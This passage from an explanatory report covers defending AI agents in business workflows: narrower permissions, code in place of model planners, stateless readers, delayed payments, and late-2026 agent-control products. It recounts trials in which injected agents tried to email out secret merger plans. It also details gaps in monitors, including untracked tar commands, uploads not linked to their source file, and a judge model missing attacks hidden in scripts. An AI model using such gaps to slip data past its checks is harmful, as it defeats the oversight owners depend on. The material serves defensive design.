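Translation into logic is more useful for the company's replies to suppliers. A wrong promise about payment terms could be expensive, the terms rarely change, and a person can answer whenever the service doesn't approve the draft.

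### Giving the checks less to do

The company can also redesign the system so that there is less to check. Reducing permissions is probably the best place to start. In FORGE's trials with secret files, an agent with top-secret clearance read the merger plans that the attacker wanted, and only the rule on outgoing email prevented a leak. FORGE blocked nine such emails in five trials. When the agent had a lower clearance, the plans never appeared in its list of files, so it could not have leaked them even if the email rule had failed. It tried to email outsiders only twice, and FORGE blocked both attempts.

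With typed messages, ordinary code can replace the planner as well as the payer. Only two requests then come from a model, one to read the inbox and one to submit a form with the supplier, the amount and the order number. If the checks wrongly block 2% of each kind of request, the share of proper invoices stopped falls from 13% to 4%.

Merging the three models into one would also remove the messages, but then a model that reads strangers' emails would have access to the bank. Replacing the planner and the payer with code is much safer.

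Liu and colleagues describe another simplification, in which models keep no memory between requests. The company could start a fresh reader for each invoice and give it no access to old notes, so that a note planted by one supplier couldn't affect the next invoice. But shared memory helps models work faster and interpret requests in context. Without it, for example, a reader would have no record that a supplier always sends its credit notes late.

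Finally, the company can delay the irreversible step. If approved payments wait in a queue until the evening, the owner can review one list and cancel any mistakes before money moves. This delays payments by a few hours, which hardly matters for most invoices.

### What companies offered in late 2026

Several large technology companies offer parts of this arrangement. In its documentation as of mid-2026, AWS tells customers who use Automated Reasoning checks to add separate filters for prompt injection and off-topic answers. The service can't check an answer while the model is still generating it, so users must wait for the complete text and then for the result of the check.

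For controlling what agents do on a computer, Amazon introduced Strands Box in October 2026. It runs an agent in a closed environment and applies rules written in Dogwood. Those rules can lose track of a secret file after several copies, and Sistla and colleagues, who built the competing Tether, describe two further gaps:

- Strands Box records which files a command reads and writes only for commands built into its own shell. Other permitted programs, such as the archiving tool tar, run separately without these records.
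- The record of an upload includes the destination and the size, but not which file the agent sent. A rule has to infer this from the files that the same command read.

OpenShell, which Nvidia presented in September, limits which files an agent can use and which network addresses each program can contact, and a solver can check whether one policy permits more than another. In the company inventory example, however, OpenShell would allow both uploads of the status report, because its rules can't trace an upload's contents to the file they came from. Tether would block the second upload, but its tracing component is still a prototype. It can read encrypted web traffic only for the simulated sites in its tests, so a company would need to add a proxy that decrypts real traffic.

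Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a judge model in its auto mode, and OpenAI's uses one called Auto-review. Sistla and colleagues tested only auto mode, which missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same recorded run. Microsoft offers label tracking in its Agent Framework and, experimentally, in GitHub Copilot CLI.

A company can add its own gate to some of these products. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to Copilot Chat, the coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor. FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until two scanners had examined every recent edit, one for security flaws and the other for exposed passwords and keys. The rule is exact about whether the scans took place, but if a scanner misses a password, FORGE still lets the agent publish it.
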